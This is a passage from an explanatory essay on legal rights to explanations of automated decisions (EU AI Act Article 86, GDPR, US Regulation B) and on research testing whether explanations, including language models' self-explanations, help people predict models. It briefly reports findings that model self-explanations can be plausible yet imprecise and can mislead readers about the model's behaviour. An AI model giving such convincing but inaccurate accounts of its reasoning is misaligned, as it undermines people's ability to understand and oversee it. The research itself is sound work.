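Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It applies when an organization makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), she can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's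 main elements.

Article 86 applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. The list covers sensitive uses, including hiring, school admissions and, as the law firm Cobalt notes, assessing creditworthiness. Ana's scorecard might not count as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs. A table of points that the lender's staff wrote by hand arguably doesn't do that.

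Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where EU law does not already provide one, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 should matter more where a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer considers a model's score and then refuses a loan, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply, but the applicant could use Article 86 to ask what part the model played. BEUC, a European consumer group that had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the answer must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 does not mention challenging a decision, though the Act's preamble says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

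As the law is written, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. That was the general start date in the original Act, and amendments in July 2026 kept it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the obligations that follow. Those sections start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not cover it. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, neither of which would stop a bank from explaining a refusal.

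Two other provisions may make the right unusable for now. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

The other obstacle is Article 111, which Osborne Clarke also reproduces as amended. It exempts operators, meaning both the organizations that build high-risk systems and those that use them, if the system was already in use before the postponed rules start and its design does not change significantly after that. Read literally, a bank that starts using a credit model in 2026 and leaves its design alone would not owe an Article 86 explanation even in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. The amended Act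 does not settle whether the exemption was meant to remove an applicant's right to an explanation, but the preamble to the amendments discusses it in terms of manufacturers, certification and product design, which gives her some basis for arguing that it was not.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

American credit law has a narrower rule that is much easier to apply. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, whereas CK had to ask for her explanation and then sue for it.

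The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. It cannot just say that Ana failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The European duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" is similar, but an American lender can meet its own duty in a few words, without explaining how its system works.

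The commentary has more force than ordinary guidance because the statute protects lenders who follow it in good faith. Under the commentary, lenders can choose the principal reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with people at or just above the pass mark, the method that made time at address the reason for Ana's refusal. They can also compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results to one of these two.

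Suppose that the averages for all the lender's applicants are 30 for income, 30 for payment history and 9 for time at address.

| Factor | Ana | People who just pass | Difference | All applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 20 | +2 | 30 | −8 |
| Payment history | 26 | 25 | +1 | 30 | −4 |
| Time at address | 4 | 15 | −11 | 9 | −5 |
| Total | 52 | 60 | −8 | 69 | −17 |

Ana falls furthest short of applicants as a whole on income. The two methods give different answers because the people who just pass in this example have modest incomes but make up for them by living longer at the same address, while the typical applicant earns more and moves more often. The lender's letter to Ana could truthfully give either "length of residence" or "income" as the principal reason, and the commentary would support either.

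Either letter could help her with a new application, because eight more points from any source would get her to 60. The difference between the letters matters much more if she wants to challenge the refusal. If the lender has recorded the wrong date for her move, a letter about length of residence gives her a reason to check the date. After a letter about income, she would check her payslips instead and might never discover the error.

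The lender could add more reasons. Ana is below the average for all applicants on all three factors, so a lender using that comparison could list them all. But that list would include everything the scorecard considers, so she wouldn't know which factor to look at.

The counterfactual that the European court suggested does not depend on which group's average the lender uses, because Ana needed eight more points regardless. But the lender still has to choose which change to describe, and could tell her about income without mentioning her address.

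### When the model is more than a scorecard

The commentary's methods rely on each factor having its own score, as in Ana's table. In most machine-learning models, factors interact, so there is no fixed number of points for income and no average to compare it with.

A lender can estimate one with SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for a baseline group. For a model that only adds points, the usual form of SHAP gives exactly the differences in the table. Ana's values are −8, −4 and −5 when the baseline is all applicants, and they sum to −17, the difference between her total and the average. Her values are +2, +1 and −11 when the baseline is people who just passed. A lender can therefore change the stated reason by changing the baseline, without changing the model or the decision.

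With a more complicated model, the lender still has to choose a baseline, and the values are also estimates. The lender would have trouble showing that its results are "substantially similar" to those of the commentary's methods, because those methods use factor scores, which such a model doesn't have.

The CFPB addressed AI models directly in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it said that a lender may not just tick the nearest item on the CFPB's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so anyone who wants to rely on either circular should check that it is still in force. A lender's basic duty does not depend on the circulars, however. Regulation B itself requires specific principal reasons,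 and it has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

### What legal experts thought of standard explanations

State and colleagues asked academics and practitioners who work on law and AI whether a company could meet its legal duties by running a widely available method, such as SHAP or counterfactuals, and sending out the result. The experts considered a bank that uses an automated system to decide on credit applications. They looked at several kinds of explanation of its decisions, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which point to a similar applicant who got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

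The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they left out necessary information. They had mixed views on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and the researchers could not say that any one method did. An explanation seemed more compliant to the experts when it helped people exercise their rights, which is close to the Court of Justice's reasoning in CK's case. The researchers also raise the problem that a company and its customer may want different things from an explanation. In Ana's letter, for example, a lender choosing between "income" and "length of residence" might prefer the reason less likely to lead to a complaint.

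The researchers selected a small group of experts, so the study cannot show what lawyers in general think. They also designed it while the AI Act was still a draft, before the court had suggested that a counterfactual might be enough. An expert might view a contrastive explanation more favorably today. Still, if specialists had trouble understanding these explanations, ordinary loan applicants would probably have more, although the study did not test any.

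### Giving developers a policy to follow

Explanations might improve if developers had clear rules to follow. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this in two experiments with 194 participants on a graduate course about building machine-learning software. The participants had to explain an imaginary low-cost device that uses photographs of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

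Each participant received a working model and a policy to comply with. The task, about eight hours of work, was to write a general account of the device, like a handbook, and an explanation of an individual result, like a handout for a patient. Participants had already had 160 minutes of lectures on explanation and transparency, two readings and an 80-minute lab session, mostly about technical methods such as LIME.

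In the first experiment, the researchers varied the policy they gave participants. Some got a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which recommends plain-language documentation and clear, timely and accessible explanations. Others also got a detailed list of requirements. The researchers told some participants that the policy was meant to help people work effectively with AI, others that it was meant to preserve people's dignity, and the rest nothing about its purpose. Neither the added detail nor the stated purpose made much difference. Participants often ignored the policy, and the quality of their explanations was low.

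The second experiment enforced the policy more strictly, and specified that the handbook was for nurses and volunteers and the handout for patients. Participants complied with more of the formal requirements, but most of the explanations were still poorly suited to their intended readers. Some were technically wrong, some relied on medical jargon, and many ignored how a clinic works. The most common fault was writing for other developers. Participants were mostly competent at producing technical explanations with standard software, but often failed to consider how a nurse or patient would use them.

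Nahar and colleagues concede that a policy without further training or support may have been bound to fail, since aviation and medical regulators rely on consultants, specialists and layers of internal control. The participants were also students doing coursework, so their mistakes could not harm patients or lead to fines. A bank facing a lawsuit would have stronger reasons to get its letters right and more money to spend on them. But Regulation B and the GDPR, much like the policies in the experiment, give developers only general instructions about wording, and a bank could formally comply with either and still leave its customers confused.

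The researchers judged the explanations from the point of view of nurses and patients, after interviewing regulators, medical professionals and people with diabetes, and attending large diabetes conferences over two years. Their low opinion of the handouts is therefore well informed, but it is still an expert's estimate of what a patient would understand, much like a judge's view of whether a decision letter is clear.

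## Testing whether people can predict a model

Researchers can test what people understand from an explanation by showing it to them and then asking questions about the model, usually what it will output for a different input. The answers are easy to check because the researchers can run the model.

### What it means to simulate a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treated simulatability as a property of the model. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. Ana's scorecard easily meets this definition because it takes only three lookups and a sum. Lipton noted that size can matter more than the type of model. A scorecard with thousands of factors could be harder to work through than a small neural network. A decision tree might be too large to take in as a whole, even if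 following one applicant through it takes only a few steps.

Nobody could work through a large language model by hand, so these models are not simulatable in Lipton's sense. But people can often predict things without being able to reproduce the mechanism, and the tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017 require only the right answer. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person is given an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would need to change to get a different, desired output.

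Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual task by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output, because this was easier to do on a large scale than collecting people's own edits. Language model researchers generally use this version. It requires more knowledge in one respect. Ana could pass the original test by finding a single change that gets her the loan, such as a much higher income, but to pass Hase and Bansal's she would have to predict the results of changes somebody else chose, including some too small to help.

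Simulatability in this newer sense depends on the model, the explanation and the person. A statistician and a first-time borrower could read the same letter and differ greatly in how well they predict what the lender's model will do.

### A standard experiment

Hase and Bansal's forward test has four stages. A participant first studies 16 examples, each with the model's output and the correct answer but no explanation. Next, she predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. She then studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations, and finally predicts the outputs for the same new inputs a second time. The researchers compare both rounds of predictions with the model's actual outputs and attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations.

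Their counterfactual test is shorter. The participant sees an input, the correct answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicts the output for the edited version. Then she sees an explanation of the original output and predicts again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the first prediction as P(x, y, x′) and the second as P(x, y, e, x′), where x is the original input, y is the output, x′ is the edited input and e is the explanation. The explanation is the only new information in the second prediction.

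Suppose a researcher runs a counterfactual test on Ana's refusal, with ten edited applications. The predictor sees the facts in each application but not the points table or the pass mark. At first he assumes lenders care about income, so he guesses the model will accept anyone who earns more than Ana and refuse everyone else. Then he reads the lender's letter, which gives the reason as "too short a time at address". Now he guesses the model will accept anyone who has lived at their address longer than Ana has.

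Ana's own scores were 22 for income, 26 for payment history and 4 for time at address. Each row below changes one or two of them.

| Changed scores | Total | Model's output | Guess without the letter | Guess with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address 8 | 56 | Refuse | Refuse ✓ | Accept ✗ |
| Address 12 | 60 | Accept | Refuse ✗ | Accept ✓ |
| Address 15 | 63 | Accept | Refuse ✗ | Accept ✓ |
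| Address 2 | 50 | Refuse | Refuse ✓ | Refuse ✓ |
| Income 26 | 56 | Refuse | Accept ✗ | Refuse ✓ |
| Income 30 | 60 | Accept | Accept ✓ | Refuse ✗ |
| Income 18 | 48 | Refuse | Refuse ✓ | Refuse ✓ |
| Payment history 30 | 56 | Refuse | Refuse ✓ | Refuse ✓ |
| Payment history 20 | 46 | Refuse | Refuse ✓ | Refuse ✓ |
| Income 18, address 18 | 62 | Accept | Refuse ✗ | Accept ✓ |

He gets six right without the letter and eight with it. The simulatability gain is the difference between the two accuracies:

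Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2

Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest gain that was possible, to get the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation) = 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5

The predictor's score could have risen by four, and it rose by two with the letter, so the letter produced half of the possible improvement. An NSG of 1 would mean that he got everything right with the letter, 0 that his score didn't change, and a negative value that he did worse after reading it.

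The letter corrected four of his guesses but spoiled two that he had got right. He wrongly expected the model to accept someone with a slightly longer time at address, and to refuse someone with a much higher income. He made both mistakes because the letter gave "too short a time at address" as a reason for the refusal, but did not say that Ana was eight points short or that eight more points from any source would have changed the result. Someone who knew that and had the points table would get all ten right, for a gain of 0.4 and an NSG of 1.

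Researchers use different scores. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) divides accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them, which for Ana's letter gives 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Raising accuracy from 90% to 100% gives an NSG of 1 and a ratio of 1.11, while raising it from 50% to 60% gives an NSG of 0.2 and a ratio of 1.2. The simulatability gain is 0.1 in both cases.

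NSG is also unstable when people already predict well. If the predictor had started with nine correct guesses out of ten, one more would have given him an NSG of 1 and one fewer an NSG of −1. Mayne and colleagues warn about this instability, which is a good reason to report the two accuracies along with the NSG.

### Choices that change the score

The letter's score depends heavily on which applications the researcher tests. Five of the ten rows change Ana's time at address. On those, the predictor gets two right without the letter and four with it, a gain of 0.4. On the other five, he gets four right with or without the letter, so the gain is zero. A lender could therefore raise its letters' scores by testing mostly changes to the factors the letters mention.

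The mix of outputs also affects scores. The model refuses six of the ten applications, so a predictor who said "refuse" every time would get six right without reading anything. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that each had a 50% chance of leaving the model's output unchanged, which makes it harder to score well by always giving the same answer.

Mayne and colleagues list several mistakes in choosing test cases. If the researcher changes only one factor at a time, the test can miss interactions between factors. If a program edits inputs at random, the edited inputs may make no sense. Mayne's group found that one earlier method produced medically inconsistent breast cancer patients. If the new input is too far from the original, predicting the output may require facts that there was no reason to include in the explanation. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier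 than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The test question is then whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, and a good prediction requires knowing the model's estimate of the bill's weight. Mayne's group avoided these problems by pairing real records that differed in at most two features.

Hase and Bansal accepted strange edits, including one that made a film review read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." They admitted that no real reviewer would write like this, but they wanted to test everything the model might do, including how it handles such sentences. That seems reasonable for an engineer looking for odd behavior, but a test of a lender's letters would be more informative if it used applications that people might actually submit.

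Some test cases can't be answered from the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asked people to predict an output only if the explanation logically implied one, and left the other cases out of the score. Without such a rule, people disagreed about which cases counted. One explanation compared the lifespans of two animals, and the new question was "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some people thought the explanation implied an answer, because the question also required comparing lifespans. Others pointed out that it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. A strict reader of Ana's letter might decline to predict most of the ten applications, because the letter does not say how long is long enough. Leaving those applications out of the score would remove the cases that show this gap.

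### What predictors already know

People in these tests can use their own knowledge of the task to predict a model's answers. Hase and Bansal's film review model classified about 81% of reviews correctly. In ordinary use, someone who correctly judged each review for herself would match the model about four times in five without understanding how it works. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal gave participants equal numbers of cases that the model had got right and wrong, so that this strategy would succeed only half the time. But the test then no longer resembles ordinary use, in which the model makes far fewer mistakes.

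Clear instructions can also help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) told participants to predict the "robot's" answer rather than give the one they thought was right.

Participants also learn during the experiment. Colin and colleagues object to designs in which the same people always predict first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone might improve the second round. Hase and Bansal use this design, and participants in their forward test also see the training examples again. Colin's group assigned different people to each condition. They also added a condition with heatmaps unrelated to the model, in case any colorful picture made people pay more attention.

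An explanation can also give the answer away. A standard LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so in a forward test a participant could read off the output. Colin and colleagues imagine a heatmap that encodes the output, which would let people predict perfectly without learning anything about how the model works. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that controls for this. A simpler remedy is to explain some cases and test people on others, which is why Hase and Bansal separated their examples from their test inputs.

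Hiding the explanations during the prediction stage makes the test partly a test of memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to make predictions. Colin's group also hid the explanations during the test, but let people look back at the training examples. A loan applicant can keep the letter in front of her, so a researcher studying how useful it is to her would have little reason to make her memorize it.

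### The first careful experiments

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and the 39 sessions produced 2,166 predictions about two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were small neural networks that researchers could train easily in 2020.

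The participants saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights to words or facts. Anchor stated a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same. The "decision boundary" method showed a series of edits that led to the opposite output, and the "prototype" method showed a similar known case. The fifth kind combined the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations. The first two columns of figures group the answers by subject, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

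| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, for LIME on the income task and for prototypes in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant. With twenty comparisons, you would expect about one to look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The estimates were also imprecise. The true effect of LIME on the income task could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 points. The experiment is better evidence that explanations often fail to help much than that any particular method works.

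One failure resembles the problem with Ana's letter. The model rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film, simple in form" as positive. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that similar reviews containing that word would very probably be rated positive. The researchers then changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the model rated the new version negative. The explanation did not cover reviews without the word, and only 7 of the 13 predictions that people made after seeing an explanation of any kind were right. Similarly, a reader of the inspector's letter in Mrs Porter's case could not tell what would happen if one of her circumstances changed.

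Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that people predicted better from explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. So a lender might learn little about whether customers understood its letters by asking whether they liked them.

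Colin and colleagues ran a larger study, with 1,150 people recruited online, to test heatmaps that mark which parts of an image influenced a model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. The study covered six kinds of heatmap and three tasks, each with about 240 participants whose data were usable.

In the first task, a model used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. After the last round of training, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted 63% of its outputs, while people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84%. The second task was to distinguish two families of leaves, which most people cannot do. The best heatmaps raised accuracy by about an eighth on average. In the third task, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no kind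 of heatmap helped. The unrelated heatmaps slightly lowered people's accuracy on the husky and fox tasks and slightly raised it on the leaf task, so attention alone does not explain the successes.

The researchers explain the fox results by arguing that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model used but not what about that part mattered. This is obvious when the highlighted area is snow, but a fox's ear could matter for its shape, size or color. They found some support for this explanation, as heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two kinds of image looked alike. A lender's letter that lists only "payment history" has the same weakness, because Ana cannot tell whether the problem is one missed payment or too few years of records.

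Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people. Some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. Faithfulness may still matter, because the measures may be poor and the six methods' heatmaps also differed in detail and appearance.

Results like these were typical. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies that tested explanations on people. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they did when that understanding was tested.

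### Different tasks need different explanations

The results are mixed partly because the tasks differ. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict the outputs of neural networks that graded wines and classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each case had six attributes. Some participants saw a weight for each attribute, some saw a decision tree of if-then rules, and some saw both. Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had fairly regular effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less regular. People also had more trouble using the rules from memory than when they could see the tree.

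Bin Rawshan's group used the original counterfactual task, in which participants had to change one attribute to get a different output. People did worse at this than at forward simulation. The researchers attributed the difference to having to reason backward from the desired result. That probably explains part of the difference, but changing an attribute at random may well succeed less often than guessing on the forward questions, which is right half the time. The result is still discouraging for Ana, who has to find a change that works when she reapplies.

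She needs to know how far an attribute has to move before the output changes. Weights show only which attributes matter most, while a rule includes the threshold. That threshold may be wrong, because the weights and rules in this experiment were approximations of the neural networks. When the researchers simulated their participants' reasoning, edits worked better if they went well past the point where, according to the explanation, the output would change.

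Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, found another difference between the tasks. They used simulated users to work out which qualities an explanation needs, then checked the results with people. Faithfulness was important for forward simulation, while counterfactual simulation needed robustness, meaning that similar inputs should get similar explanations. This makes sense because a person in a counterfactual test applies the explanation of one case to a similar one. Suppose the lender's model gave time at address as the reason for Ana's result, but income as the reason for an almost identical applicant's. Even if both reasons were true, Ana's letter would be a poor guide to the other applicant's result.

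Nofshin's group also tested whether people could spot an AI that had relied on a forbidden feature, such as an applicant's gender, and found that faithfulness mattered here too. A compliance officer checking for this wants to know about even a small influence of gender, while an applicant who wants to reapply may prefer to hear only about the largest factors. A bank therefore couldn't use a single prediction score to decide which explanation to give each of them.

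### When explanations are partly wrong

Colin's group could not isolate the effect of faithfulness, because their heatmaps differed in other ways too. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only faithfulness, which they call correctness. They showed people wavy lines on a graph and asked whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B.

The researchers used a simple rule in place of a real AI. They drew each line by adding random wobble to a single bump, and the line belonged to class A if the bump was a peak and class B if it was a valley. The bump took up 15% of the line and could be anywhere. Because the wobble also produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, people could not easily find the bump without help. The explanation was a heatmap that showed where the bump was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it could stay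 on the screen during the test without giving the answer away. Prior knowledge was not a problem either, because people have no existing beliefs about how such lines should be classified.

The 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree. Baer's team randomly assigned them to four groups. In one group, the heatmaps marked the right part of the line, with a little blurring and noise added for realism. In the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighted area so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump. Each person made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, so they could not pick a favorable analysis after seeing the results.

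| Correctness of heatmaps | People | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit a fall of nearly 15 percentage points about as well as no fall. The researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%.

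Baer and colleagues suggest that once heatmap correctness drops below a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, further errors make little difference. That may be right, but people with 70% correct heatmaps were already so close to chance that their accuracy could hardly fall further. Accuracy might have declined more steadily on an easier task, where people started further above chance.

The averages also obscure large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right, while many of the others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. The errors mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmaps at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A bank that tested its explanations on staff and reported only an average could easily miss it if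 half of them had learned nothing.

Baer and colleagues cannot say why so many people failed with correct heatmaps. Some people seem to have looked only at the colors. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described the heatmap, for example saying that the AI "focused on the hot areas", and never mentioned the line underneath. But only six of them were in the group with fully correct heatmaps, so this cannot explain most of the failures in that group.

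People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the groups whose heatmaps were 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% respectively agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although both groups predicted its behavior barely better than guessing. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed, and those who agreed tended to predict somewhat better. At the other levels of correctness, people's stated understanding had almost no relationship to how well they predicted.

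Everyone in the experiment had a heatmap, so we cannot calculate a simulatability gain. If people without one would have guessed at random, as the design makes likely, fully correct heatmaps would have produced a gain of 0.19 and an NSG of 0.38. The lack of a group without heatmaps matters more for the heatmaps with errors, because we cannot tell whether a heatmap that is 55% correct is useless or draws people away from the right part of the line.

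### Right predictions from the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two said they had found no pattern or described only the heatmap. Wrong answers across the study included the line's overall trend, how much it varied and where the highlighted area was.

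Luck is a poor explanation for these eleven people's scores. Someone guessing at random gets 16 or more out of 20 about once in 170 attempts, so you would expect fewer than one such score among 51 participants. They must have learned something that matched the AI's outputs.

The high scorers may have learned the right rule without being able to put it into words. Describing an abstract squiggle in a sentence or two is hard, and so is marking the descriptions. The two researchers who marked them initially disagreed about 27 of the 200. People can also recognize a face or a grammatical mistake without knowing how to explain it. If so, the high scorers understood the AI well enough, and the written question was a bad test of their understanding.

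Alternatively, some of them may have used a different rule that usually gives the same answer. A line has to rise to reach a peak, so someone who looked for a rise at the start of the highlighted area would often choose class A correctly. They might then write that the AI looks for an upward trend. Baer and colleagues could not tell from one written answer which had happened.

Ana's ten applications show that someone can predict most of a model's decisions correctly with a false rule. After reading the letter, the predictor believed that the model accepts anyone who has lived at their address longer than Ana has. Using this false rule, he predicted eight of the ten decisions correctly. If the researcher had left out the applications with 8 points for address and 30 for income, the predictor would have scored eight out of eight, but he would still have been wrong about a rich applicant who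 moved last week.

A correct prediction is evidence that the person's idea of the model matches the model on that case. It shows more if the test includes cases where likely misunderstandings of the model would lead to wrong predictions. The researcher has to think of those misunderstandings in advance, which is easy for a scorecard with three factors but much harder for a language model, whose output might depend on almost anything in the text.

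People who knew the rule did not always predict well either. With heatmaps that were 85% correct, 17 people described the right rule, but nine of them scored below 80%. They may have known what to look for but been misled because the heatmap highlighted an area slightly to one side of it. Some may also not have understood the rule well, since the researchers gave credit for brief answers, such as a mention of "peaks".

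Listening to people as they work can help separate these possibilities. Before their main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted the wine and mushroom models. Given a list of weights, some students did rough arithmetic with all of them, while others relied on the attributes that seemed most influential. When they had to change an output, some adjusted whatever attribute came to mind. All of these methods produce some correct answers, so scores alone would not show which one a student used.

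## Whether language models' accounts of themselves help predict them

Most of the explanations in those experiments came from separate software, which produced heatmaps, rules or lists of weights. Researchers have also run counterfactual tests on language models' self-explanations. Some studies find a clear benefit and others find none. In most of the recent ones, another language model made the predictions.

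### Precision and generality

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers "no", its explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* used this example to introduce two measures. Precision is how often the model answers follow-up questions as its explanation led people to expect. Generality is how varied those follow-up questions are.

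An explanation can easily be precise or broad without being both. "The model refuses anyone with exactly Ana's three scores" is perfectly precise, but it covers only applicants who match her on all three. "The model refuses anyone with 4 points for time at address" covers many more people, but it is wrong about an applicant who also has 30 for income and 26 for payment history, because the model accepts that applicant's total of 60.

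The study tested GPT-4 and other models on multi-step factual questions and on judging the quality of responses. The precision of the models' explanations was low and did not correlate with their plausibility. Training models on people's ratings could therefore make their explanations more convincing without making them more useful for predicting the model.

These tests used questions with short, fixed answers. When a model writes a paragraph, nobody can predict its exact words, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into small pieces of information. If GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event, human annotators checked whether a new article had a key event and whether the model's summary mentioned it.

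About 81% to 89% of the expected pieces appeared in the news summaries, but only 51% to 59% appeared in the medical suggestions, where the explanations linked a patient's symptoms to advice. The medical explanations were also less general, since they applied only to patients with nearly the same symptoms.

The high precision scores for news are weak evidence that the explanations help, because any competent summary mentions the key event and a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. Precision doesn't compare predictions made with and without the explanation. The test of Ana's letter does make this comparison, and the predictor got six out of ten right before seeing the letter and eight with it.

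### A test of 18 models

Mayne and colleagues measured how much language models' explanations help predict their behavior. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven public datasets. Six of the datasets contain records much like Ana's file, and the models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh contains traffic dilemmas about whom a car should spare.

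Each of 18 models answered the questions and explained its answers. Five language models, rather than people, then predicted each model's answer to the second question in each pair, once without the explanation and once with it. The table shows results for six of the 18 models, averaged over the five predictors. NSG, as before, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produced.

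| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

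Explanations from all 18 models helped predict their behavior. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a tiny model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, also fairly small. Larger Qwen models produced more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

The benefit varied much more between tasks. Averaged across models, the NSG was 42.8% for diabetes records but only 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so predictors would have done much better if they had ignored its explanations. Qwen 3 32B's explanations also helped less when the two records differed in more features.

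Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne's team estimated that a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The NSG with each model's explanations was about 35%, so the explanations left out much that was predictable.

### What the gain consists of

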